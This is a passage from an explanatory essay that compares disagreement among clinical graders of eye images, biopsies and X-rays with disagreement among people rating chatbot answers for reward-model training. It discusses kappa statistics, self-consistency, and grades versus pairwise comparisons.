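Of the 385 eyes that all three specialists graded the same, 361 were graded healthy. When the majority saw any disease, the third specialist usually gave a different grade. The bottom two rows contain too few eyes to say much about advanced disease, but the fall in unanimity from 71 percent to 24 and then 8 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

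When Grzybowski and colleagues reduced the five grades to a referral decision, with moderate disease as the threshold, the three specialists agreed on 588 of 669 eyes, or 88 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore between grades that lead to the same decision. The 88 percent is limited reassurance, however, because few patients needed referral. Only 36 of the 335 patients had a final grade above mild, and the specialists disagreed about whether to refer 26 patients. They had graded only two of those 36 unanimously, although these are the patients a screening programme is meant to find.

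### Breast and prostate biopsies

Pathologists diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, and for breast biopsies they use what amounts to a four-step scale. "Benign" tissue is harmless. "Atypia" means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. In "ductal carcinoma in situ" the cancer cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and in "invasive" cancer they have. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists in eight American states each read 60 biopsies, one slide per biopsy, for a total of 6,900 diagnoses. Three specialists had already read all the slides alone and then met to settle their differences, which gave the researchers a reference standard. The 115 matched it 75 percent of the time overall, but far less often for one category:

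| Reference diagnosis | Same diagnosis | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive | 96% | 4% | – |

Raters can miss a middle category on an ordinal scale in two directions, but this only partly explains the result for atypia, because carcinoma in situ is also a middle category and did much better. Atypia also seems to occupy a narrow band between two broader categories, so a small difference in perception or cut-point can move a slide into a neighboring category. Even the three specialists' first readings matched the diagnosis they later settled on in only 80 percent of atypia cases, compared with 97 percent of carcinoma in situ cases.

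The overall figure of 75 percent reflects the slides as much as the pathologists. The researchers chose them so that 30 percent showed atypia, which is much rarer in practice. According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, pathologists would disagree with the reference panel on an estimated 8 percent or so of an ordinary mix of biopsies, not 25 percent. But atypia is still hard to diagnose. If a pathologist in everyday practice diagnoses it from one slide, the panel would call the tissue less serious 54 percent of the time and more serious 9 percent of the time.

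This is compatible with the table, in which pathologists were twice as likely to underrate atypia as to overrate it, because the table covers slides that the panel called atypia, while the estimate covers slides that a pathologist called atypia. Benign biopsies are so common that even the small share wrongly labelled atypia outnumbers the correct atypia diagnoses. The same can happen in chatbot data. If seriously harmful answers are rare, raters could miss many of them, and most of the answers they label "seriously harmful" could still be harmless.

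In prostate cancer, pathologists sort tumours into five grade groups by how abnormal the tissue looks. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a review, describes a comparison in which 85 pathologists and trainees graded biopsies that experts had already graded by consensus. They graded 22.5 percent of cases too low and 7 percent too high. Random errors should have been more evenly balanced, unless most of the cases were near the top of the scale. The imbalance suggests that many pathologists share a tendency to grade too low.

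### The same reader twice

How often a rater repeats their own grades limits how often two raters can agree. Suppose one rater gives an item grade $k$ with probability $p_k$ and another does so with probability $q_k$, and their errors are independent. The first rater's grades on two occasions match with probability $\sum p_k^2$, the second rater's with probability $\sum q_k^2$, and one rater's grade matches the other's with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. A standard result, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, then gives

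$$\sum_k p_k q_k \le \sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2 \cdot \sum_k q_k^2}$$

Raters A and B from the previous section repeated their own grades for one answer 47 and 51 percent of the time, so they could not have matched each other more than 49 percent of the time. They matched only 34 percent of the time because their cut-points differed. The same limit holds for agreement rates averaged over many items. It applies only to agreement between single grades, so the pooled grades of a group can be more consistent than those of any one rater. The limit also assumes that raters have forgotten their first grades when they grade an answer again.

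The breast biopsies show how informative the limit can be. After at least nine months, 49 of the pathologists read their 60 slides again:

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 84% | 77% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive | 92% | 89% |

For atypia, pathologists agreed with themselves barely more often than with one another. If training had given them all the same cut-points but left each one as inconsistent as before, agreement might have risen from 43 percent to roughly 53 percent. A much larger increase would also have required training to make each pathologist more consistent.

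The study of premature babies' eyes suggests the opposite, since each eye doctor graded consistently but the doctors differed widely from one another. The study designs may explain part of the contrast, because the eye doctors saw repeated images within one set, while the pathologists waited most of a year before grading the same cases again. Still, the two studies suggest that shared cut-points could improve agreement a good deal for plus disease but rather little for atypia.

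Pathologists still contradict themselves when the gap between readings is only a day. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* reports on 751 pathologists who learned to estimate what share of tumour cells carry PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose drugs. They scored 15 samples on one day and again on the next, giving 4,441 pairs of scores. Both scores fell on the same side of a 1 percent cut-off in 95.9 percent of pairs, and on the same side of a 50 percent cut-off in 91.4 percent. So even when scores were reduced to two categories, newly trained readers reversed themselves in 4 to 9 percent of cases. At the 50 percent cut-off, 171 scores changed from negative to positive and 207 changed the other way, as we would expect from random error.

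### How often preferences diverge

Builders of preference datasets often publish only the majority vote or the average, so readers can't see who disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained and released the individual ratings behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked one response as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response separately on a five-point scale. The team converted these scores into preferences for about 12,000 pairs, counting a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

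The team called a pair of responses "diverging" if raters preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverged and quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, 24 percent diverged and kappa was 0.389. The HelpSteer2 figures include high-disagreement pairs that the dataset's makers left out of their main release. Excluding such pairs raises kappa without changing any ratings.

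Some of these disagreements were strong. In samples that Zhang and colleagues set aside for testing, 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs, about one in eight overall, had at least one rater who thought the first response significantly better and another who thought the second was. On the −3 to +3 scale from the first section, that would be like one rater choosing −2 and another +2. In several clinical studies, by contrast, most disagreement is between adjacent grades.

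The shares of 39 and 24 percent depend on how many people rated each pair. Suppose each rater independently has a 10 percent chance of choosing the less popular response. Three raters will then fail to be unanimous 27 percent of the time, four raters 34 percent and five raters 41 percent. Likewise, the three Polish specialists would have been unanimous less often if a fourth had joined them.

### Ten causes of diverging preferences

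To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause, then tested them on 50 more pairs from each. The examples are from their own table, in slightly simplified form:

| Cause | Example of the difference between two responses | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
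| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or a page with headings, on two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | More or less technical accounts of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One rejects physical punishment of pets and the other lists acceptable ways | 16% | 0% |
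| Capabilities | One says it can't evaluate a garbled sum and the other tries | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | One declines to help plan a video game about overthrowing the government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Different objections to a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Two different wrong algorithms for a mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 160 percent because raters can disagree about one pair for several reasons. For example, a long answer with headings may divide them over both length and format. The causes of disagreement also depend on what people asked. Disputes over safety and over comparisons between two refusals were common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, so no single percentage describes preference data in general.

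Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not rater mistakes. The table supports part of this conclusion, since errors in the responses contributed to only 14 and 24 percent of the disagreements. But the team inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the raters for their reasons. When three team members independently coded the same pairs, their kappa was just under 0.6, which means they differed a fair amount on the causes. With samples this small, a figure such as 44 percent is also uncertain by ten points or more in either direction.

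No rater in this analysis judged the same pair twice, which is a more basic gap in the argument. A rater who prefers the short answer about necklaces may always like short answers or may have been in a hurry that afternoon, and the category "length" covers both cases.

### One set of responses, rated in two ways

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, came close to a repeat-rating study by having 33 computer science students judge 720 conversations twice, in different formats. The conversations came from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, and each had two possible responses. In one format, the students rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and said which was better and whether by a little or a lot. Two students judged each item. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately did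 not define it.

When rating single responses, the two students gave the same grade 36 percent of the time. They differed by one grade 36 percent of the time, by two grades 18 percent, and by three or four grades 10 percent. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for graded preferences, so neither format produced clearly better agreement.

Asking the same student in a different format produced about as much disagreement as asking a different student. The researchers turned each student's ratings of single responses into preferences by checking which response got the higher rating. They compared these with the preferences the same student stated directly, counting "no preference" as a third option, and the two matched 60 percent of the time. When two different students both stated preferences directly, they matched 59 percent of the time.

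Kappa was 0.50 for the same student across formats and 0.40 for different students within one format, values that allow for a slightly larger role for personal taste. Students might also repeat their judgments much more reliably when asked in the same format, so this is a harsh test. Even so, if most disagreement had come from firm, lasting preferences, the same student should have agreed across formats much more often than two different students agreed with each other.

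Dsouza and Kovatchev also looked at how far the students differed on each item in each format, and found a correlation of only 0.2 between the formats. Items that split the students strongly in one format usually didn't in the other, so the disagreement wasn't simply due to certain responses being impossible to rate. This matters to anyone who plans to delete disputed items, because each format would pick out a largely different set. In this dataset, removing items with gaps of three or more raised kappa from 0.48 to 0.70 for single ratings and from 0.43 to 0.72 for preferences. Some of that increase was inevitable, because the deleted items were the ones with the most disagreement.

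### Raters who contradict themselves

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looks at people who accidentally rated the same chatbot answer more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people score answers out of 100, it finds 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical answer to an identical prompt differed by at least 15 points. The average gap in these cases was 35 points. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10 points, then 50, then 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

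The paper attributes 25 of the 44 cases to people who had no real preference and 14 to people who formed one on the spot. These labels are the researchers' interpretations. More importantly, they chose the cases because the scores differed, so the 44 cases show that raters can contradict themselves but not how often they do. The paper also estimates how often a rater gives inconsistent scores to nearly identical prompts, but its figures conflict. The main table gives 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent), while an appendix with the same similarity threshold gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55 percent).

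PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, gives clearer evidence. When two prompts made the same request in different words, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. However, there were only three such pairs, and a single researcher judged them equivalent.

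*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the spread of each person's scores within a theme with the spread in random sets of that person's scores. Someone who sensibly gives 10 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a request for help with stalking looks inconsistent by this measure. Because the measure doesn't use repeated judgments, the 18.6 percent figure doesn't show how many labels depend on people who can't repeat their own judgments.

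The supposedly inconsistent half of the raters also scored prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing them takes out many of the more lenient people, so some verdicts would change even if everyone were perfectly consistent. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6 percent, and it leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. The result does show that the choice of raters affects the labels, particularly when only five people vote.

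Experts do not always give the same score twice. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine specialists in language technology and information technology who had scored business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size. About three months later, the team asked for new scores on some of the proposals. Of these scores, 37.5 percent stayed the same, 37.5 percent rose by one point and 25 percent fell by one. The team doesn't report how many scores this covers. The percentages would fit as few as eight (three unchanged, three up and two down), which would be very weak evidence.

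*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends showing each rater 5 to 8 percent of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. This would measure how often raters agree with their own earlier ratings, as the second readings did for the breast pathologists. For a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent would add only $250 to a budget of $5,000.

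### Why the kappas cannot be ranked

It is tempting to put the kappa of 0.30 for plus disease beside the 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and conclude that contractors rating a chatbot agree better than eye doctors. The numbers come from different calculations on different kinds of item:

| Source | What people rated | Kind of kappa | Compared with | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleck and colleagues | Plus disease, three levels | Unweighted | Each other | 0.30 |
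| Grzybowski and colleagues | Diabetic retinopathy, five grades | Cohen's, weighting not stated | Each other | 0.31 to 0.40 |
| Grzybowski and colleagues | The same eyes | Cohen's, weighting not stated | The final grade | 0.52 to 0.78 |
| *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, on one study of 15 readers | Prostate cancer, five groups | Quadratic | Expert consensus | 0.82 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref | Quadratic | Each other | 0.27 |
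| Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | Quadratic | Each other | 0.39 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Response quality, five grades | Quadratic | Each other | 0.48 |

Weighting kappa can change which group of raters appears to agree more. The students who rated response quality used all five grades about equally often, so two of them would have matched by chance roughly 20 percent of the time. They matched 36 percent of the time, which gives an unweighted kappa of about 0.2, compared with the published weighted kappa of 0.48. The students score lower than the eye doctors when both are measured by unweighted kappa, the method used for plus disease. That doesn't prove that the doctors agree better, because the other differences remain.

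One of these is the standard of comparison. Both rows for the Polish specialists cover the same people grading the same eyes. Their kappas are much higher in the second row because it compares them with a final grade that their own votes and discussions had set.

Agreement also depends on which cases are rated. Fleck and colleagues selected eyes to cover a range of severity, while the Polish patients came from ordinary screening and were mostly healthy. People who build preference datasets choose both the prompts and the models that answer them. If a dataset pairs a strong model with a weak one, raters will agree more often than if it pairs two equally good models.

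Studies also differ in the unit that raters judge. An eye doctor may grade one image, one eye or one patient, while a chatbot rater may score one response or the difference between two. A harsh rater who takes a point off both responses still reports the same difference between them, so preferences remove some of the severity that lowers agreement on single scores. But the difference also includes the random errors in both scores, which lowers agreement. Readers can't tell from a published kappa which effect was larger.

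These problems arise even within a single disease. Grzybowski and colleagues collected earlier studies of diabetic retinopathy and found kappas from 0.22 to 0.91. The studies differed so much in design that the team saw no meaningful way to compare these values.

Plain percent agreement is no safer. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five people judged AI-generated videos. They agreed 77 percent of the time when they passed or failed one video and 55 percent of the time when they compared two. But the kappas for the two tasks, 0.49 and 0.35, imply that chance alone would have produced about 55 percent agreement in the first task and 30 percent in the second. Most of the 22-point gap therefore comes from how many answers people could choose between and how often they used each one.

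To compare the two fields fairly, we would need a full record of which rater gave which grade, so that we could calculate the same statistic for both, and raters who had judged some items twice. It would also help if the same people did both tasks, such as physicians who grade patients' images and rate a chatbot's medical answers. Until we have such data, we can learn more from the patterns of disagreement than from the sizes of the kappas.

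### Different reasons for the same gap

Some clinical disagreements arise because a grader misses something visible. For four of the Polish patients, the three specialists and an AI screening program all gave different grades. In two of these cases, a specialist had reported no disease although the photographs showed several lesions, which Grzybowski and colleagues could explain only as human error. They also cite an earlier study in which graders overlooked microaneurysms, mistook dust on the lens for disease, or could not tell a microaneurysm from a small haemorrhage. The nearest equivalent in preference data is the "errors" category, in which a rater may fail to notice that a response is wrong. In both settings, looking more carefully can give a rater a good reason to change their judgement.

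Other clinical disagreements concern where one category ends and the next begins, as with plus disease and atypia. Some disagreements about chatbot answers are similar, such as when two raters agree that an answer is somewhat too long but differ over whether that makes it a 2 or a 3. But differing cut-points can't explain why one rater strongly prefers a long answer and another strongly prefers a short one.

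Chatbot raters can disagree about whether a feature counts for or against a response. One rater may see a refusal as responsible and another may see it as useless, even though both understood the response. Clinicians rarely disagree in this way. Two ophthalmologists may disagree about whether an eye has severe retinopathy, but neither thinks that retinal bleeding is good.

Lin and colleagues give some reason for caution about asking raters to spell out their criteria. They tried to make a language model imitate each of their nine specialists, first using only the specialist's background and then adding the specialist's own written criteria. Adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine and more accurate for one. Perhaps the specialists could not fully describe how they judged, or the technique for changing the model handled long descriptions badly. The specialists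 also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising.

Unclear instructions cause disagreement in both fields. The other two of the four Polish patients had scars from earlier laser treatment, and the specialists were unsure how to grade treated eyes. The usual convention is to count them as proliferative, which makes medical sense because these patients belong in a specialist clinic whether or not the disease is active. A developer could likewise tell raters how to judge a response when a request has two reasonable readings.

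## Experiments that set grades against side-by-side comparisons

Raters who differ only in their cut-points should still put items in the same order. Researchers can test this by having the same people grade a set of items and compare them in pairs. If the raters agree on the order but not on the grades, using comparisons instead of grades might avoid the disagreement.

### Six experts and 34 infant eyes

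In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) tested both methods with six specialists who each had at least ten years' experience of the disease. The specialists classified 34 images as normal, pre-plus or plus. They also compared images in pairs, picking the one with more severe disease. Weighted kappa between two specialists' classifications averaged 0.27 and ranged from 0.06 to 0.63. The correlation between two specialists' severity rankings, which were derived from the comparisons, averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.93.

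The team built the rankings with the Elo method, which comes from chess. Every image starts with the same rating, say 1500. When an expert compares images A and B, the method first works out how likely A is to be chosen as more severe, given the current ratings:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. After the expert chooses, A's rating changes:

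$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 if the expert chose A and 0 if not, and $K$ sets the size of the step. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. With $K = 32$, two images that both start at 1500 move to 1516 and 1484 after one comparison. When an image rated 1900 is compared with one rated 1500, it gains only 3 points if it wins, because that result was expected, but drops 29 if it loses. After many comparisons, the ratings rank the images by severity.

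Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues conclude that experts see plus disease as a continuum, and that they agree poorly on an image's class (0.27) but well on relative severity (0.84). The gap between the two figures supports this conclusion but exaggerates the benefit of comparison.

### Why 0.27 and 0.84 are not comparable

Kappa and correlation can differ widely even on the same grades. Raters A and B, the invented pair who graded ten answers in the section on measurement theory, had a linear-weighted kappa of 0.57 but an ordinary correlation of 0.82. Correlation ignores any constant difference between raters, so it doesn't show that B grades more severely. A ranking uses no cut-points, so an expert who thinks half the images show plus disease can produce the same order as one who thinks a tenth do.

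A ranking also pools many judgments. The 34 images make 561 pairs, and an expert who judged all of them would see each image 33 times, so random errors would partly cancel. Repeated grading would have a similar effect. If two raters' single grades correlate at $r$, and only random error keeps them apart, the averages of $n$ independent grades from each correlate at

$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

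With $r = 0.4$ and ten grades each, the correlation rises to 0.87 without a single comparison.

The grades already contained most of the information about order. When Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues ranked images by their average grade, that ranking correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from side-by-side comparisons. Averaging works here because the experts' cut-points differ. An eye that two experts call pre-plus and a third calls plus probably looks worse than one that all three call pre-plus.

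The experiment is still good evidence about the cause of the disagreement. If some experts had judged mainly how wide the vessels were and others how twisted, their rankings would have conflicted, but an average correlation of 0.84 means they can have conflicted only to a limited extent. The experiment is much weaker evidence that comparing images improves anyone's judgment.

In a larger set of 100 images, rankings by expert and non-expert graders, two of whom were not physicians, correlated at 0.97. This suggests that ranking the images takes less expertise than deciding where plus disease begins.

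Blurred X-rays provide a cleaner test because the right answer is known. In *Pairwise comparison versus Likert scale for biomedical image assessment*, researchers digitally blurred one chest X-ray to make ten images of varying sharpness. Readers rated each image on a ten-point scale and also compared the images in pairs. The researchers then measured agreement with the true sharpness, using a form of correlation that also falls when scores are shifted or stretched:

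| Method | Agreement with true sharpness |
|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.83 |
| Ratings, repeated | 0.87 |
| Ratings, with reference images to hand | 0.91 |
| Ratings converted to ranks | 0.99 |
| Pairwise comparison | 1.0 |

Almost all of the ratings' disadvantage compared with side-by-side comparisons disappeared when the researchers kept only the order of the ratings. The readers had seen the order correctly but used the numbers unevenly. However, ten versions of one X-ray that differ in a single respect are far easier to rank than infants' eyes.

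Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022) used correlation for both formats in *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*. Two technicians judged how badly movement had spoiled 50 brain scans, first on a four-grade scale and then by comparing every pair. Their comparisons correlated better than their grades. Using correlation for both removes the mismatch in statistics but not the effect of pooling judgments, since each technician graded each scan once but compared it 49 times.

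### Knee X-rays that share a grade

Comparison can also reveal differences that a scale is too coarse to record. *Clinicians' heuristic assessments of radiographs compared with Kellgren-Lawrence and Ahlbäck ordinal grading* (Pedersen, Geoffroy Mongelard and colleagues, 2021) used 1,087 X-rays of arthritic knees from patients listed for knee replacement. Thirteen surgeons made 17,207 comparisons between randomly paired X-rays, each time choosing the knee they thought would trouble the patient more. They were told to ignore formal grades. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gave each X-ray a severity score. Two radiologists separately graded the X-rays on two standard scales and settled their differences by consensus.

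The team then checked how well each measure predicted the surgeons' choices, using a statistic on which 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect prediction. The Bradley-Terry scores reached 0.97, the six-grade Ahlbäck scale 0.88, and the five-grade Kellgren-Lawrence scale 0.80.

The figure of 0.97 is inflated because Pedersen and colleagues tested the scores only on the choices they had fitted them to. The surgeons and radiologists were also different people answering different questions.

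The Kellgren-Lawrence scale's figure is low because the radiologists put 74 percent of the knees in grade 3. Two randomly chosen X-rays had the same grade about 58 percent of the time, and for those pairs the scale could not predict which one a surgeon would pick. Even if it had been right about every other pair, it would have scored only about 0.83, close to its actual 0.80. The grades put knees in a sensible order but hardly distinguished among patients who were nearly all ill enough for surgery. Graders of chatbot answers will have the same problem if most answers deserve a 3 or a 4.

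### Training image models on comparisons

If comparisons carry more information than grades, a model should learn more from them. Hanif, Yıldız and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Improved Training Efficiency for Retinopathy of Prematurity Deep Learning Models*, using two small sets of infant eye images, one of 100 and one of 30. Experts had assigned each image a class and, separately, chosen the more severe image in each pair. The team trained networks on one type of label or the other, then used 5,561 other images to test how well the networks separated normal eyes from the rest, and eyes with plus disease from the rest.

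With equal numbers of labels, the networks trained on comparisons were more accurate on both tasks and both datasets. With equal numbers of images, their advantage was statistically significant only in the smaller dataset, where the training sets contained three or six images. In both experiments, the gap narrowed as the training sets grew.

The experiments matched the number of labels but not the effort, because each comparison requires the expert to look at two images. Hanif and colleagues describe comparison labels as more expensive to obtain. They also ran each experiment only three times at each size. The results support using comparisons when images are very scarce, which is common in medicine, but reward models usually train on thousands of judgments.

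### When ratings and rankings of chatbot answers conflict

An early experiment with language models seemed to show that the two formats contradict each other most of the time. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had crowd workers judge 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model of that year. Thirteen workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared answers in pairs, with four workers judging each item. The team converted the ratings into preferences and found that they disagreed with the direct comparisons in about 60 percent of pairs:

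| Preference implied by ratings | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of these conflicts are mild. In 45 percent of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. The two formats produced opposite preferences in only 14 percent of pairs.

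Some of the remaining conflict between grades and comparisons probably comes from using different people for each. Even within the comparison format, one worker matched the majority of three others only 63 percent of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. Dsouza and Kovatchev, whose students used both formats, found that the formats matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for Bansal and colleagues. The two studies also differed in other ways, but using different people for each format will usually make the formats look less compatible than they are.

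Bansal and colleagues also found that the choice of feedback format can affect how good a model appears. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people compared answers with those of a reference model, the answers picked by the comparison-trained reward model won 45.1 percent of the time, those picked by the ratings-trained one 39.2 percent, and ordinary Alpaca answers 33.9 percent. When people rated answers singly, the answers picked by the two reward models beat ordinary ones by almost the same amount, 4.3 and 5 points.

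The second difference is well within sampling error for 553 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that each format favours the model trained on it. But the advantage of training on comparisons appeared only when people judged the results by comparison. The language models are long outdated, but a developer who trains and tests in one format could still mistake a good fit to that format for a better model.

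### The same responses, rated and compared

The fairest test for reward models collects both grades and comparisons on the same responses, each for its own purpose. Wang and colleagues did this in HelpSteer2-Preference. Three to five contractors saw each pair of responses, scored both for helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which they preferred and by how much, with a written reason.

The contractors showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of the pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness score. Like the knees in grade 3, these responses shared a grade but were not equally good. Overall, though, the preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in score. The contractors gave both judgments in one sitting with both responses in view, so they may have kept their preferences in line with the scores they had just assigned.

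Raw quadratic-weighted kappa for the preferences was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar votes for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three votes were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Excluding pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. No one changed a judgment; kappa rose because votes and pairs were removed, as it did when Dsouza and Kovatchev deleted disputed items.

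Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of data, starting from the same language model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must give the better of two responses a higher score:

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, also using preference strength | 92.7 |
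| Regression first, then Bradley-Terry with strength | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best pure Bradley-Terry model scored 0.3 points apart, a gap too small to show which is better. The format mattered less than whether training used all the information in the judgments, as the researchers also concluded. The gain from combining the formats suggests that each contains information the other lacks, though the combined model also went through two rounds of training. RewardBench only tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, so it doesn't measure whether regression learned what a 3 out of 4 means.

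### Newer comparisons of formats

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, avoided most of the weaknesses of earlier experiments. They asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings for composition, colour, brushwork, artistic conception and overall quality. Five experts judged each type of painting, first rating each work from 1 to 5 and then, after a two-day break, comparing works in pairs. No medical test can confirm a judgment of beauty, so this task resembles rating helpfulness more closely than grading eyes does.

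The experts used the rating scale very differently. One gave an average of 2.30 and another 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10 to 81 percent. The team converted the ratings into preferences on the same pairs, so that one statistic could serve for both formats:

| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa on the same pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| All five experts agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
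| Correlation of one expert's ranking with the panel's | 0.860 | 0.791 |
| Correlation of three experts' ranking with the panel's | 0.947 | 0.910 |
| Total expert time | 108 hours | 7 hours |

Agreement was higher for comparisons than for ratings on every measure, but the difference in kappa was 0.07, much smaller than the apparent increase from 0.27 to 0.84. Part of the advantage for comparisons may come from familiarity, since the experts had rated every painting before they compared any.

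Comparing also took about 15 times as long as rating, and three experts' ratings matched their panel's ranking better (0.910) than one expert's comparisons did (0.860). These figures are rough because each panel includes the experts being tested, but a project with a fixed budget might still learn more about the order of its items by hiring more people to rate them.

Translation offers a hint about why comparison helps. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each text in three formats. In one, they marked the errors in a single translation. In another, they marked errors in two translations shown side by side. In the last, they simply said which of the two was better and by how much. Agreement on which translation was better, measured by a statistic similar to kappa,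 changed as follows:

| Languages | One translation, errors marked | Two side by side, errors marked | Two side by side, preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The only large gain came when translators saw both texts together and still marked the errors in each. Asking only for a preference was barely better than having them judge one text at a time. Seeing the texts together also made translators more consistent in marking errors that appeared in both texts. For Chinese to English, they marked the same words as wrong 67.5 percent of the time, up from 27 percent. A chatbot project could likewise show raters two answers together and ask for a separate, reasoned grade for each.

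Comparing answers side by side can also draw attention to irrelevant differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four language models as judges. They rewrote each judge's lower-rated answer to be more assertive, wordy or flattering, then repeated the evaluation. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 percent of cases when comparing answers and 9 percent when scoring them separately.

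A judge that gave everything a 5 would never switch, so a low rate of switching doesn't prove good judgment. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases, yet called a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of direct comparisons. We don't know whether people are as easily distracted. If they are, leaving out the tie option, as Wang and colleagues did, could cause differences in tone to be recorded as preferences in the training data.

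Raters can also be inconsistent with themselves when they compare answers side by side. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of cases. The figure was 73.9 percent when they had first said "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had said "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that gap could easily be chance.

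### What comparison gives up

A choice between two answers doesn't show whether either is good. A rater may call the first answer slightly better whether both give dangerous medical advice or both give excellent advice. Bradley-Terry training determines scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so it treats these two cases alike. Before training, Wang and colleagues removed the votes that called both responses invalid. Their best model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and no score in that range marks an answer as acceptable.

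Zhao and colleagues combined the two formats, using comparisons to order the paintings and grades to restore a fixed scale. For each quality judged, they picked a few paintings that the experts had almost unanimously graded 2, 3 or 4. They ran Elo on the comparisons and, after each pass through the data, moved the Elo ratings of these paintings part of the way back towards values that matched their grades.

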